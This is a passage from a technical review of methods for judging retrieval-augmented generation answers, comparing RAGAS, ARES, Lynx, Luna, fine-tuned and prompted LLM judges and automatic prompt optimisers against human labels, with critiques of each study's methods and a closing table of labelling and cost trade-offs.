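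However, a low error is easy to achieve when a dataset's contexts are all about equally relevant. If nearly all of them were about 5% relevant, a program that always answered "5%" would have a tiny error without reading anything. Friel and colleagues don't report the error of such a program, so the 0.06 on FinQA may partly reflect how little relevance varies between its contexts.

The relevance labels are also less certain than the labels for unsupported answers. The researchers checked them against only 40 examples they had annotated themselves, and GPT-4 agreed with their annotations on 78% of the text. With that much disagreement, a difference of 0.02 between two judges is little evidence that one is better.

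### Which answer do people prefer?

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, compared several evaluation frameworks with human preferences instead of GPT-4's labels. They ran eight RAG systems on questions from ten domains and took 280 pairs of answers. Each pair came from two systems answering the same question, so question difficulty couldn't inflate the results. Two annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the difference between the two answers' scores on each metric.

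The full results don't show the same clear lead for RAGAS over ARES as the paper's main table, which includes only the best metric from each framework. In that table, the Pearson correlations for overall preference were 0.48 for RAGAS, 0.35 for TruLens and 0.18 for ARES.

| Metric | Needs a reference answer? | Correlation with overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS answer similarity | Yes | 0.48 |
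| RAGAS answer correctness | Yes | 0.38 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | No | 0.10 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | No | 0.08 |
| ARES answer relevance | No | 0.18 |
| ARES answer faithfulness | No | 0.09 |
| TruLens answer relevance | No | 0.35 |
| TruLens groundedness | No | 0.19 |
| RAGChecker's own metric | Yes | 0.62 |
| The other annotator | – | 0.70 |

RAGAS's best metric only compares embeddings and doesn't use an LLM judge. Without references, RAGAS and ARES both did badly. With 280 pairs, a correlation below about 0.12 could be noise, so neither of RAGAS's reference-free metrics clearly did better than chance.

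The ARES rows aren't evidence about fine-tuning either. Ru and colleagues describe both ARES metrics as prompts to a language model, and they used Llama 3 70B for every framework where they could. They seem to have tested ARES's prompts without its trained classifiers. This kind of test also disadvantages a yes-or-no prompt, because two decent answers will both get a "yes" and the difference between their scores will be zero.

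The setup favoured metrics that use references. Annotators were helped by critiques from GPT-4, which had compared each answer with the reference. The eight systems were also all between 88% and 96% faithful by RAGChecker's own measure, so faithfulness could rarely decide which answer was better. The figure for RAGAS faithfulness is low for much the same reason as in Brabant's study at Orange, which is that the annotators were judging something other than faithfulness.

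TruLens's answer relevance reached 0.35 with a generic prompt and no reference, so lack of tailoring alone can't explain RAGAS's lower figure. A more likely cause is RAGAS's method of guessing the question from the answer.

### Lynx and the errors it learned to find

Some companies fine-tune a single model to check faithfulness in every domain. Because these checkers aren't trained on the customer's own documents, a win for one of them is evidence that fine-tuning helps, but not that tailoring a judge to the customer's domain does.

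In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on 2,400 examples to label an answer "PASS" or "FAIL" and explain why. To test it, they built HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 answers from six sources. For four of the sources, GPT-4o made the bad answers by subtly changing correct ones. Lynx's training data included bad answers made the same way. The table shows accuracy.

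| Dataset | Source of the bad answers | RAGAS | Llama 3 70B, untrained | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | GPT-4o's changes | 59.6% | 69.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| CovidQA | GPT-4o's changes | 75.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| FinanceBench | GPT-4o's changes | 59.5% | 72.7% | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o's changes | 67.7% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 82.1% |
| HaluEval | Models told to hallucinate | 70.6% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
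| RAGTruth | Models' ordinary mistakes | 75.8% | 83.8% | 80.2% | 84.3% |
| Overall | | 66.9% | 80.1% | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Lynx beat RAGAS by 20 points but beat GPT-4o by less than one. GPT-4o had no training for the task and was given the same prompt on every dataset.

Fine-tuning improved Llama by 8 to 17 points on the four datasets with GPT-4o's changes. It added only 1.4 points on HaluEval and lowered the score on RAGTruth by 3.6 points, even though RAGTruth supplied a quarter of the training examples. Llama was already fairly accurate on those two datasets, so it had less room to improve. But the pattern suggests that Lynx also learned to spot the particular errors GPT-4o makes when prompted to spoil an answer.

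Of the six datasets, RAGTruth is the closest to what a developer would face, because models made its errors while trying to answer properly. Only 160 of its 900 test answers contain hallucinations, so a program that passed every answer would be right 82.2% of the time, more often than Lynx. Adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data raised accuracy on RAGTruth to 85.8% but slightly lowered it on four of the other five datasets.

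The comparison also put RAGAS at a disadvantage. Ravi and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if its faithfulness score was below 0.5, but HaluBench labels an answer a failure if any of its content is unsupported. If an answer has three supported claims and one invented one, and RAGAS judges all four correctly, it scores the answer 0.75, which the cut-off turns into a wrong "PASS".

Many HaluBench answers are just a word or a number, and RAGAS sometimes can't score them. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* used only HaluBench answers of at least three tokens, but RAGAS still sometimes extracted no statements. Removing the answers that RAGAS or UpTrain couldn't score left 7,703.

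The model behind RAGAS probably mattered as well. With Ravi and colleagues' own prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the usual choice at the time, was right only 58.7% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 86.5% of the time with the same prompt and no fine-tuning.

### Are trained checkers still ahead?

Later evidence doesn't show a clear lead for trained checkers. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) tested how well different judges detected incorrect answers. It compared three trained checkers (Lynx, Vectara's HHEM and Prometheus 2) with GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model given an untailored prompt. Prometheus 2 was trained on ratings of many kinds of answers.

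GPT-4o mini beat all three trained checkers on one finance dataset and the two that were tested on the other, FinanceBench. It was also the better choice on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Prometheus did better than GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA and on ELI5, a set of simplified explanations. Sardana left Lynx out of four of the six datasets, including FinanceBench, because Lynx had been trained on them. Lynx wasn't among the best on either of the other two.

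Prometheus also had a scoring guide adapted to each dataset. The PubMedQA guide, for example, marks answers down for speculation and misused technical terms. This may have helped it on medical questions, but it still did worse than GPT-4o mini on finance questions, even with a guide adapted to finance.

The Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) performed best overall. It combines a model's assessment of its own answer with the consistency of several sampled answers. It ran on GPT-4o mini and needed no special training. Cleanlab, the company behind TLM, hosts the study's code, so the ranking warrants some caution.

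A prompted judge can be much more accurate with a stronger model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judges on FaithBench, a set of human-labelled article summaries on which earlier hallucination detectors had often disagreed. With the paper's prompting method, accuracy ranged from 60.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.0% for o3-mini-high, a model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o reached 79.5%. A majority vote among several models was no more accurate than o3-mini-high alone.

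Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, also found that LLM judges commonly agree with people more closely than other faithfulness metrics do. Their review covers summaries and translations as well as question answering.

The case for trained checkers is stronger on cost. According to *HalluGuard* (2025), the checker MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at a lower price on tests that require combining several facts. *HalluGuard* also describes Granite Guardian 3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters that gives a yes-or-no verdict with or without its reasoning. A small model can run on a company's own computers, which keeps customers' questions private, and it can check each answer before the customer sees it.

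These tests predate the models developers can now use. A one-point lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of how a trained checker would compare with a current model. Patronus AI, the company that built Lynx, has retired it as a product, according to its documentation page *Research paper*.

### From medical abstracts to contracts and tables

In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) tested how well a checker works on documents that differ from its training data. Luna is another DeBERTa model from Galileo, which designed it to work in many industries without retraining.

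Luna estimates how well the context supports each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. It splits a long context into windows and gives every answer token j a probability of support p in each window i. The probability that the answer contains a hallucination is

P(hallucination) = 1 − minⱼ maxᵢ pⱼᵢ

The maximum lets the evidence for a claim come from any part of the context, and the minimum scores the answer by its least supported token. Suppose Orange's system correctly says that cancellation is free but invents a refund. The tokens about cancellation might get 0.95 in one window, but if the highest score for "refund" in any window is 0.10, the hallucination probability is 0.90. Adding eight true claims wouldn't lower that probability, but it would raise the RAGAS score from 1/2 to 9/10. Some of the difference between the two systems may therefore come from the formula rather than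 the training.

Belyi and colleagues trained one version of Luna on all five domains in their data and another only on general knowledge and biomedical research. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the labels. The table gives the AUROC in the three domains left out of the second version's training.

| Judge | Customer support | Finance | Legal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
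| GPT-3.5, several responses combined | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Luna, trained on all domains | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Luna, trained on the other two domains | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Luna's performance barely fell on customer support and did not fall on contracts, although legal language is very different from that of medical abstracts. On finance, its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64, below that of a single GPT-3.5 prompt. Belyi and colleagues explain that the finance questions require reasoning over tables, which this version of Luna never saw in training. The unfamiliar reasoning therefore seems to have hurt Luna's performance more than the unfamiliar subject did.

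The version of Luna tested outside its training domains beat RAGAS in all three, but combining several responses from GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, beat that version in two.

Luna's results on RAGTruth are useful because people labelled the answers. Its F1 for finding hallucinated answers was 65.4%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo and 52.0% for RAGAS. Luna and RAGAS both used a cut-off chosen to give the best F1, while GPT-4 Turbo answered yes or no, so Luna's two-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo isn't convincing. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on RAGTruth itself, reached 78.7%. Training on the right kind of data can help a lot, as ARES argues, but it helps most when the test closely resembles the training data.

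### Moving an ARES judge to another dataset

Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ARES judges on one dataset and tested them on another. The table compares each transferred judge with the judge trained on the target dataset. All tau values include PPI with 300 human labels.

| Trained on → tested on | Quality | Accuracy, moved judge | Accuracy, target's own judge | Tau, moved judge | Tau, target's own judge |
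|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions → FEVER | Context relevance | 92.4% | 88.4% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Answer relevance | 28.4% | 78.5% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| FEVER → Natural Questions | Context relevance | 85.7% | 79.3% | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| | Answer relevance | 22.6% | 97.2% | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions → MultiRC | Context relevance | 81.5% | 85.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| | Answer relevance | 92.1% | 82.7% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
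| MultiRC → Natural Questions | Context relevance | 87.6% | 79.3% | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| | Answer relevance | 80.2% | 97.2% | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions → ReCoRD | Context relevance | 29.1% | 67.8% | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | Answer relevance | 81.2% | 92.3% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ReCoRD → Natural Questions | Context relevance | 80.1% | 79.3% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| | Answer relevance | 92.1% | 97.2% | 0.94 | 1.0 |

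In three cases, accuracy fell to between 22.6% and 29.1%, not far above the 20% a judge would get by always answering "no". The judges in these cases must have rejected most of the good items.

Two of the collapses happened between Natural Questions and FEVER. Both use Wikipedia, so the subject of the passages hardly changed, but the answers took a different form. A judge trained only on answers that were names and dates might well reject "SUPPORTS" as an answer. Judges of context relevance don't depend on the form of the answer, and they transferred well between the same two datasets.

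The context relevance results weaken the argument that a judge needs to fit its domain. In four of the six transfers, the judge trained on another dataset was more accurate than the judge trained on the target. It was slightly less accurate on MultiRC and far less accurate on ReCoRD, where both the documents and the form of the questions differed from its training data. The answer relevance results fit the argument better, since the judge trained on the target was more accurate in five of the six transfers.

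PPI kept the rankings usable. Tau averaged 0.90 for judges moved to a new dataset and 0.92 for judges trained on that dataset, and even the three collapsed judges had taus of 0.78 to 0.89. But a developer would still need 300 human labels from the new dataset, and the collapsed judges would be useless for finding individual bad answers.

It is hard to explain why the judge with 28.4% accuracy on FEVER ranked the systems better than the judge with 78.5%, or why its average confidence interval was only 7.2 points wide. With 300 labels and that many errors, the standard PPI formula would give an interval at least 10 points wide. Either one of the printed figures is wrong or ARES calculated the interval in some other way.

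The judges did poorly when the changes were larger. One trained on Natural Questions, which is in English, had a tau of 0.33 on a test in other languages. Its tau was 0.28 for matching questions to computer code and 0.38 for extracting names and other items from text. If these tests also used nine mock systems, a tau of 0.33 would mean 12 of 36 pairs were in the wrong order, while a random ranking would get about 18 wrong. For changes of this kind, Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend setting up the judges again with passages and example questions from the new domain.

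### What a fine-tuned judge forgets

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four fine-tuned judges of general chatbot answers on each other's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to choose the better of two answers, Prometheus to score one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. Here are the results for three of them and GPT-4.

| Judge | Choosing the better answer (JudgeLM's test) | Scoring answers (Prometheus's test, correlation) | Finding false answers (HaluEval) |
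|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 0.40 | – |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 0.86 | 47.9% |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 0.61 | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 0.74 | 72.5% |

On their own tests, JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 and Prometheus beat it, but each did badly on the other's. Part of the problem was the format. When Prometheus scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, still far behind GPT-4. GPT-4 had labelled both tests, which should have helped it, but that doesn't explain its lead on HaluEval.

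The fine-tuned judges had also largely stopped responding to instructions. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts for Auto-J and Prometheus to focus specifically on factual errors, both judges became 0.4 to 2.4 points less accurate on all three parts of HaluEval. A developer who wants to change what counts as relevant can add a sentence to the prompt of a prompted judge, but may need new training data for a fine-tuned one.

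Demonstrations didn't help the fine-tuned judges either. On PandaLM's test, which has human labels, adding two to four solved examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 68.2% to 41.1%. According to the paper's text, prompted models gained from demonstrations, but its results are mixed. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.4% to 70.7% on this test, while GPT-4 fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. GPT-3.5 had labelled PandaLM's training data, so if the demonstrations came from there, GPT-4 may have followed a worse standard than its own.

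Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data. One wrote its verdicts as text, another used the same underlying model with a classification layer, and the third was DeBERTa-v3-Large, which is about 20 times smaller. All three were right 81% to 82% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Their verdicts matched each other's much more closely (an F1 of 83% to 85%) than they matched GPT-4's (about 65%). The training data evidently shaped the verdicts more than the choice of model did.

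This is less of a problem for ARES than for Prometheus or Auto-J, because ARES is meant to produce a classifier for one task and one collection. But the task could change without anyone noticing. If Orange replaced its generator with one that answered in tables, or added price lists to its documents, the old judge might start rejecting good answers. New human labels would reveal the problem if Orange kept collecting them.

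A developer can also rely on a fine-tuned judge only where it is confident. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how strongly the judge favoured particular words as it wrote its verdict, compared with the model it was trained from. They sent the half of the cases where the judge was least confident to GPT-4. Across four tests, average accuracy rose from 69.7% with JudgeLM alone to 77.5% with the combination, close to GPT-4's 78.9% alone, at about half the cost in GPT-4 calls.

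## Can a prompted judge be fitted to a domain without training?

A developer can try to fit a judge to one domain by keeping a general-purpose model and changing only its prompt. The RAGAS library now lets users edit its prompts, but they must do most of the work of adapting them. There are also very few tests of edited prompts on new labelled examples from the domain they were written for.

### What users can change in RAGAS

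According to *Modifying prompts in metrics* in the current Ragas documentation, users can replace a metric's instructions, its demonstrations or both. The faithfulness metric has two prompts, so Orange could change how the judge checks statements without changing how it extracts them from the answer.

The page gives an example of a domain-specific demonstration. Its context describes machine learning as a field within artificial intelligence that lets systems learn from data. The judge should accept the statement that machine learning is a subset of AI, but reject the statement that it uses statistical techniques, which is true but missing from the context. Orange could write a similar demonstration to show the judge whether a passage about "tier 2" contracts supports a claim about Fibre Plus.

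The library can also use a language model to translate the demonstrations, with the instructions either translated or left in English. This would give Orange a French example about Einstein, which matches the language of its documents but not their subject.

Users can also write a new metric with their own prompt, which returns either a label from a fixed set or a number. This may be the most useful option for context relevance. A developer could have the judge give a yes-or-no answer on whether a passage is sufficient to answer the question, which avoids dividing by the number of sentences.

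A page in the Ragas documentation claims that a prompt suited to the domain can make a metric 10–20% more accurate, but it cites no test. It tells users to verify a customised prompt by printing it, which confirms that the new text is there but not that the judge has improved.

### Matching one expert's labels

Ragas' *How to Align an LLM as a Judge* measures the effect of a new prompt. The developers had 160 answers to business questions, each with an expert's "pass" or "fail" and brief notes on what a good answer should cover. GPT-4o mini first judged the answers with a one-sentence prompt and agreed with the expert on 121 of them (75.6%). In all 39 disagreements, the judge passed an answer that the expert had failed. The guide doesn't give the number of answers the expert failed, so these figures don't rule out a judge that passed everything.

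The developers then wrote a much longer prompt, in which they explained the abbreviations in the notes, such as "CAC" for customer acquisition cost, and told the judge to fail any answer that missed even one point. Agreement rose to 139 of 160 (86.9%). According to the logs, the second run started about an hour after the first.

However, the developers wrote the new prompt after studying the judge's errors on the same 160 answers, so some of the gain may not carry over to new answers. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the abbreviations, which are domain knowledge, and how much from the stricter rule, which would work in any domain. The original prompt only had the judge check whether the answer "contains points" from the notes, which could easily mean just some of them.

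The guide also shows that a standard can be hard to state. In their error analysis, the developers want answers to mention each point explicitly, but their new prompt accepts points that are clearly implied.

Ragas recommends 100–200 labelled examples, ideally from the person whose judgment matters most, such as a lawyer for a legal assistant. Suppose Orange labelled 200 answers, used 100 to revise the prompt and kept the rest for testing. If the judge agreed with the expert on 87 of the 100 test answers, the margin of error would be about 6.6 points, so the test could detect a large improvement but not a small one. Ragas' *Judge Alignment Quickstart* provides code for comparing two versions of a judge against human labels, but users have to find the patterns in the errors, rewrite the prompt and repeat the test themselves.

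### Having a program improve the prompt

An automatic prompt optimiser needs labelled examples and a measure of success, such as agreement with the labels. It tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, without changing the judge's weights.

Three of these optimisers come from DSPy, an open-source framework for building and tuning language-model programs:

- **COPRO** changes only the instructions. A language model proposes new versions, and the program scores them against the labels and refines them step by step.
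- **LabeledFewShot** changes only the demonstrations. It adds a chosen number of labelled examples to the prompt, picked at random.
- **MIPROv2** can change both. It collects possible demonstrations, has a model write possible instructions, and searches for a combination that works well.

Ten sets of instructions and ten sets of demonstrations make 100 combinations, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. MIPROv2 therefore tests a combination on a small batch of examples and uses the score to update a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little computation and predicts how well untested combinations will do. According to DSPy, the surrogate helps the program make better proposals over time.

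RAGAS includes MIPROv2 and a simpler genetic optimiser, which combines and mutates the best instructions over several generations. Ragas' *Optimizers API Reference* gives these figures:

| | Genetic optimiser | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Instructions | Instructions and demonstrations |
| Minimum number of labelled examples | 10 | 20 |
| Typical number of model calls | 100–500 | 200–700 |
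| Claimed improvement in accuracy | 5–8% | 8–12% |

Ragas doesn't describe the experiments behind the claimed improvements. Ten examples couldn't confirm them, because one changed verdict would move accuracy by 10 points. The code on the page also seems to keep only the instructions that MIPROv2 produces and discard the demonstrations it selects.

### RAGalyst and the meaning of its labels

Gao and colleagues tested all three DSPy optimisers for RAGalyst, their framework for evaluating RAG systems in specialised domains. Their answer correctness metric scores an answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. They tested it on 500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a dataset whose pairs people rated for similarity. One sentence in each pair served as the reference and the other as the answer. The optimisers used another 500 pairs.

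| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.622 |
| RAGAS answer correctness | 0.836 |
| Hand-written prompt | 0.874 |
| Instructions from COPRO | 0.881 |
| Instructions from MIPROv2 | 0.887 |
| Instructions from MIPROv2 and eight demonstrations | 0.894 |

These are Spearman correlations, and every method except cosine similarity used GPT-4o mini. The paper's text gives 0.843 for RAGAS instead of 0.836. About two-thirds of the improvement over RAGAS came from the hand-written prompt, which has no demonstrations and isn't specific to any domain.

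The researchers report a standard error of about 0.05 for each correlation, which would make most of the improvements look like noise. They used the formula

SE = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of pairs. But this formula gives the error on a transformed scale, Fisher's z. Converting back gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.80–0.86 for RAGAS, 0.85–0.90 for the hand-written prompt and 0.87–0.91 for the best version. The gap between RAGAS and the best version is therefore very unlikely to be chance, while the last 0.02, from optimisation, is less certain.

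The more serious problem is that MIPROv2 fitted the prompt, as it should, to labels that measured similarity rather than correctness. One demonstration in the final prompt compares "8 rockets" fired from Gaza with a reference of "Ten rockets" and gives a score of 0.7. That is reasonable for two similar headlines, but an answer with the wrong number should probably fail in a military or engineering application. MIPROv2 also dropped the hand-written descriptions of what scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 meant, and called the result a "similarity score".

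Gao and colleagues then used this prompt to grade answers on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. They had no human scores for those answers, so the correlation of 0.894 doesn't show that the prompt suits any of the three domains. They also used GPT-5 to diagnose why answers had lost marks, and it flagged excessive detail in 71% of all 1,500 cases. The reference answers were short because the model that wrote them was given only one passage, while the RAG system was given ten. A similarity score penalises the extra detail even when it is correct and useful.

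The optimisers made the judge slightly worse at answerability, RAGalyst's yes-or-no metric for whether a passage is enough to answer a question. That test used Wikipedia passages, so it doesn't show whether cybersecurity demonstrations would help the judge with cybersecurity passages.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) comes closer to the right test, but it is very small. Experts labelled 30 drug discovery samples, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1 on several qualities. LabeledFewShot took its demonstrations from 20 of them, and on the other ten, average alignment with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Changing one of the ten scores by half a point for each quality would move the average about as much, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

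### Would a stronger model do instead?

Gao and colleagues also ran their hand-written prompts with other models. These are the correlations with the human labels:

| Judge | Answer correctness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.857 | 0.436 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.874 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.849 | 0.665 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.777 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.805 | 0.752 |

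On answerability, the stronger models generally did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every optimised version of GPT-4o mini. This task needs careful reading, and the prompt states the standard clearly. On answer correctness, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o mini and even worse than RAGAS. A likely reason is that it applied the word "accurate" in the prompt strictly and scored "8 rockets" lower than the human similarity raters did. If so, it needed a better description of the raters' standard, which greater capability would not supply.

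Tests from 2026 with newer models also give mixed results. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), GPT-5's correctness scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with 40 manual labels and a weighted kappa of 0.70. But the researchers chose a mix of high-, medium- and low-scoring answers, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and excluded cases they were unsure about.

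GPT-5.4 did much worse in *Unjamming Deferrals*, although its prompt included three solved examples. On a scale from 0 to 2, it gave the student-policy assistant's answers an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. Its weighted kappa for correctness was only 0.14. The judge wasn't tested without the examples, so they may have helped, but they didn't make it as strict as the human raters.

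Using a newer model doesn't necessarily make RAGAS scores agree closely with human judgments either. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) compared human judgments with RAGAS scores from Qwen3-30B. For questions with definite answers, the correlations were 0.44 for answer completeness and 0.31 for whether the answer's claims could be verified. For open-ended questions, they fell to 0.28 and 0.14. Qwen3-30B is fairly small, so a stronger model might have done better.

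Strong judges also disagree with each other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) scored faithfulness with RAGAS 0.4 and GPT-5.1. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 examples of the same kind under the same instructions, its scores correlated with GPT-5.1's at only 0.44, and kappa was 0.35. A pass mark chosen for one judge could therefore be badly wrong for the other. Rankings were more stable, as replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the order of four RAG pipelines.

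### More explicit prompts for every domain

A developer can also switch to a better generic prompt. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) addresses several weaknesses of the RAGAS metrics without tailoring its prompts to a domain.

For context relevance, the RAGVUE judge scores each passage from 0 to 1, using a description of each range. The metric is the share of passages that score at least 0.7, the threshold for relevance. A long passage with one decisive sentence can therefore count in full. A separate metric lists the parts of the question and measures how many of them the passages cover. For Orange's customer, the parts might be whether cancelling costs anything and how long the offer lasts. This adapts the judge to each question without labels, though the judge must still correctly identify what a complete answer needs.

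RAGVUE is also stricter about faithfulness. A claim fails if the context doesn't support its names, places and dates exactly. And to show how much a score depends on the judge, RAGVUE can run a metric with several models or settings and calculate

agreement = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

If three judges give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, agreement is 0.5, and a developer should probably look at the answer. High agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because they may share a bias.

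Murugaraj and colleagues compared RAGVUE with RAGAS on 100 synthetic examples, without human ratings. Some of the answers were deliberately vague, off-topic or hallucinated. The average and spread of RAGVUE's strict faithfulness scores show that nearly all of them, and probably all, were either 0 or 1. The test therefore shows little about answers with one invented claim among several true ones.

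In one example, the question was whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The answer was "No, even though there is no strong supporting evidence". RAGAS gave it a faithfulness score of 1 and RAGVUE gave it 0. The researchers attribute this to RAGAS checking only for contradictions, but in the demonstration that its first author published, RAGAS also rejects claims the context doesn't mention. The judge may instead have checked the remark about missing evidence, much as Ericsson's judge did with refusals.

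*CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) simplifies the prompts instead. Llama 3 70B scores the whole answer from 0 to 100 on each of five qualities, without demonstrations or splitting the answer into claims. Two of the five, correctness and completeness, need a reference answer. The test used 4,719 biomedical questions and six RAG systems, and the prompts weren't specific to medicine.

The difference in relevance scores was statistically significant for 14 of 15 pairs of systems. But with so many questions, even word counts might differ significantly, so this doesn't show that people would agree with the judge. Between 65% and 85% of each system's answers also got a perfect relevance score, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

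The correctness formula gives 70% of the weight to an exact match with the reference answer and 30% to the judge's score, so a correct answer in different words can't score above 0.3. The six systems averaged about 0.2.

Muhamed compared CCRS with RAGChecker, which splits answers into claims and checks each one, and found CCRS about five times faster. CCRS's completeness score correlated at 0.50 with RAGChecker's recall, so the two scores measure related things, but Muhamed acknowledges that the study made no comparison with human judgments. RAGVUE and CCRS may well be better judges than RAGAS, but neither test can establish that.

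### What happens when the data change?

A prompt fitted to one month's questions may not suit the next month's. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. These were ordinary chatbot conversations rather than RAG answers, but a RAG judge could have the same problem.

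GPT-5.4 nano judged 500 turns of conversation in sequence, while optimisers revised its prompt at set points using the human ratings so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings. For streams in which the low ratings came first, the table shows how much the revised prompt reduced the judge's error compared with the original prompt. A negative number means the revised prompt did worse.

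| What the optimiser changed | Just before the shift | Just after the shift | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guide only | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| Instructions, then demonstrations | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Demonstrations only | 10.5% | 5.1% | 10.9% |

The revised scoring guide had more than halved the error before the shift, but for a while afterwards it did worse than the unrevised guide. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that it had become too specialised to the earlier conversations, although their experiment doesn't prove this. The best method also depended on the model. With Gemma 4 as the judge, choosing demonstrations alone reduced the error by 39.7% before the shift and 39.5% just after it.

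Revising the prompt whenever recent errors became too large worked better than following a fixed schedule. With the scoring guide, checking the last 20 ratings reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. But this required an immediate human rating of every turn, which a company like Orange wouldn't have. More realistically, the company would label a small random sample each month and test both the current and original prompts against it. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) proposes measuring the judge's agreement with people again for each new domain, since a result from another domain may not transfer.

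### Labels, cost and upkeep

The table compares the options. The figures for fine-tuning are for ARES, and other trained judges have different requirements.

| | Generic prompt | Tailored prompt | Fine-tuned judge (ARES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to build it | None | None if a person writes it, though labels help; 20–50 or more for Ragas' optimisers | At least five example questions with answers, and 150 or more labelled outputs |
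| Labels to check it | 100–200 is a reasonable start | The same, kept separate from those used to write the prompt | About 300 to rank similar systems, with PPI |
| Set-up | Almost none | Hours of an expert's time, or about 335 model calls for one run of MIPROv2 | Several hours to generate data and several more to train, on a 32 GB graphics card |
| Cost of each judgment | One or more calls to a large model | Slightly more, because the prompt is longer | Very low, on the company's own hardware |
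| If the definition of relevance changes | Choose another metric | Edit the prompt and test it again | Make new training data and retrain |
| If the documents or answers change | Test again | Test again, and compare with the generic prompt | Test again, and probably retrain |
| If the provider replaces the model | Test again | Test again, and perhaps rewrite | No effect |

A generic prompt costs nothing to set up, but a developer still needs labels to find out whether it works. Once an expert has labelled 200 examples for that purpose, using half of them to improve the prompt adds little expense. Fine-tuning is more attractive when a company has to check every answer, because the cost of calling a large model grows with use. In the test by Murugaraj and colleagues, RAGAS took about 18 seconds per answer. At that speed, grading 100,000 answers one at a time would take about three weeks.
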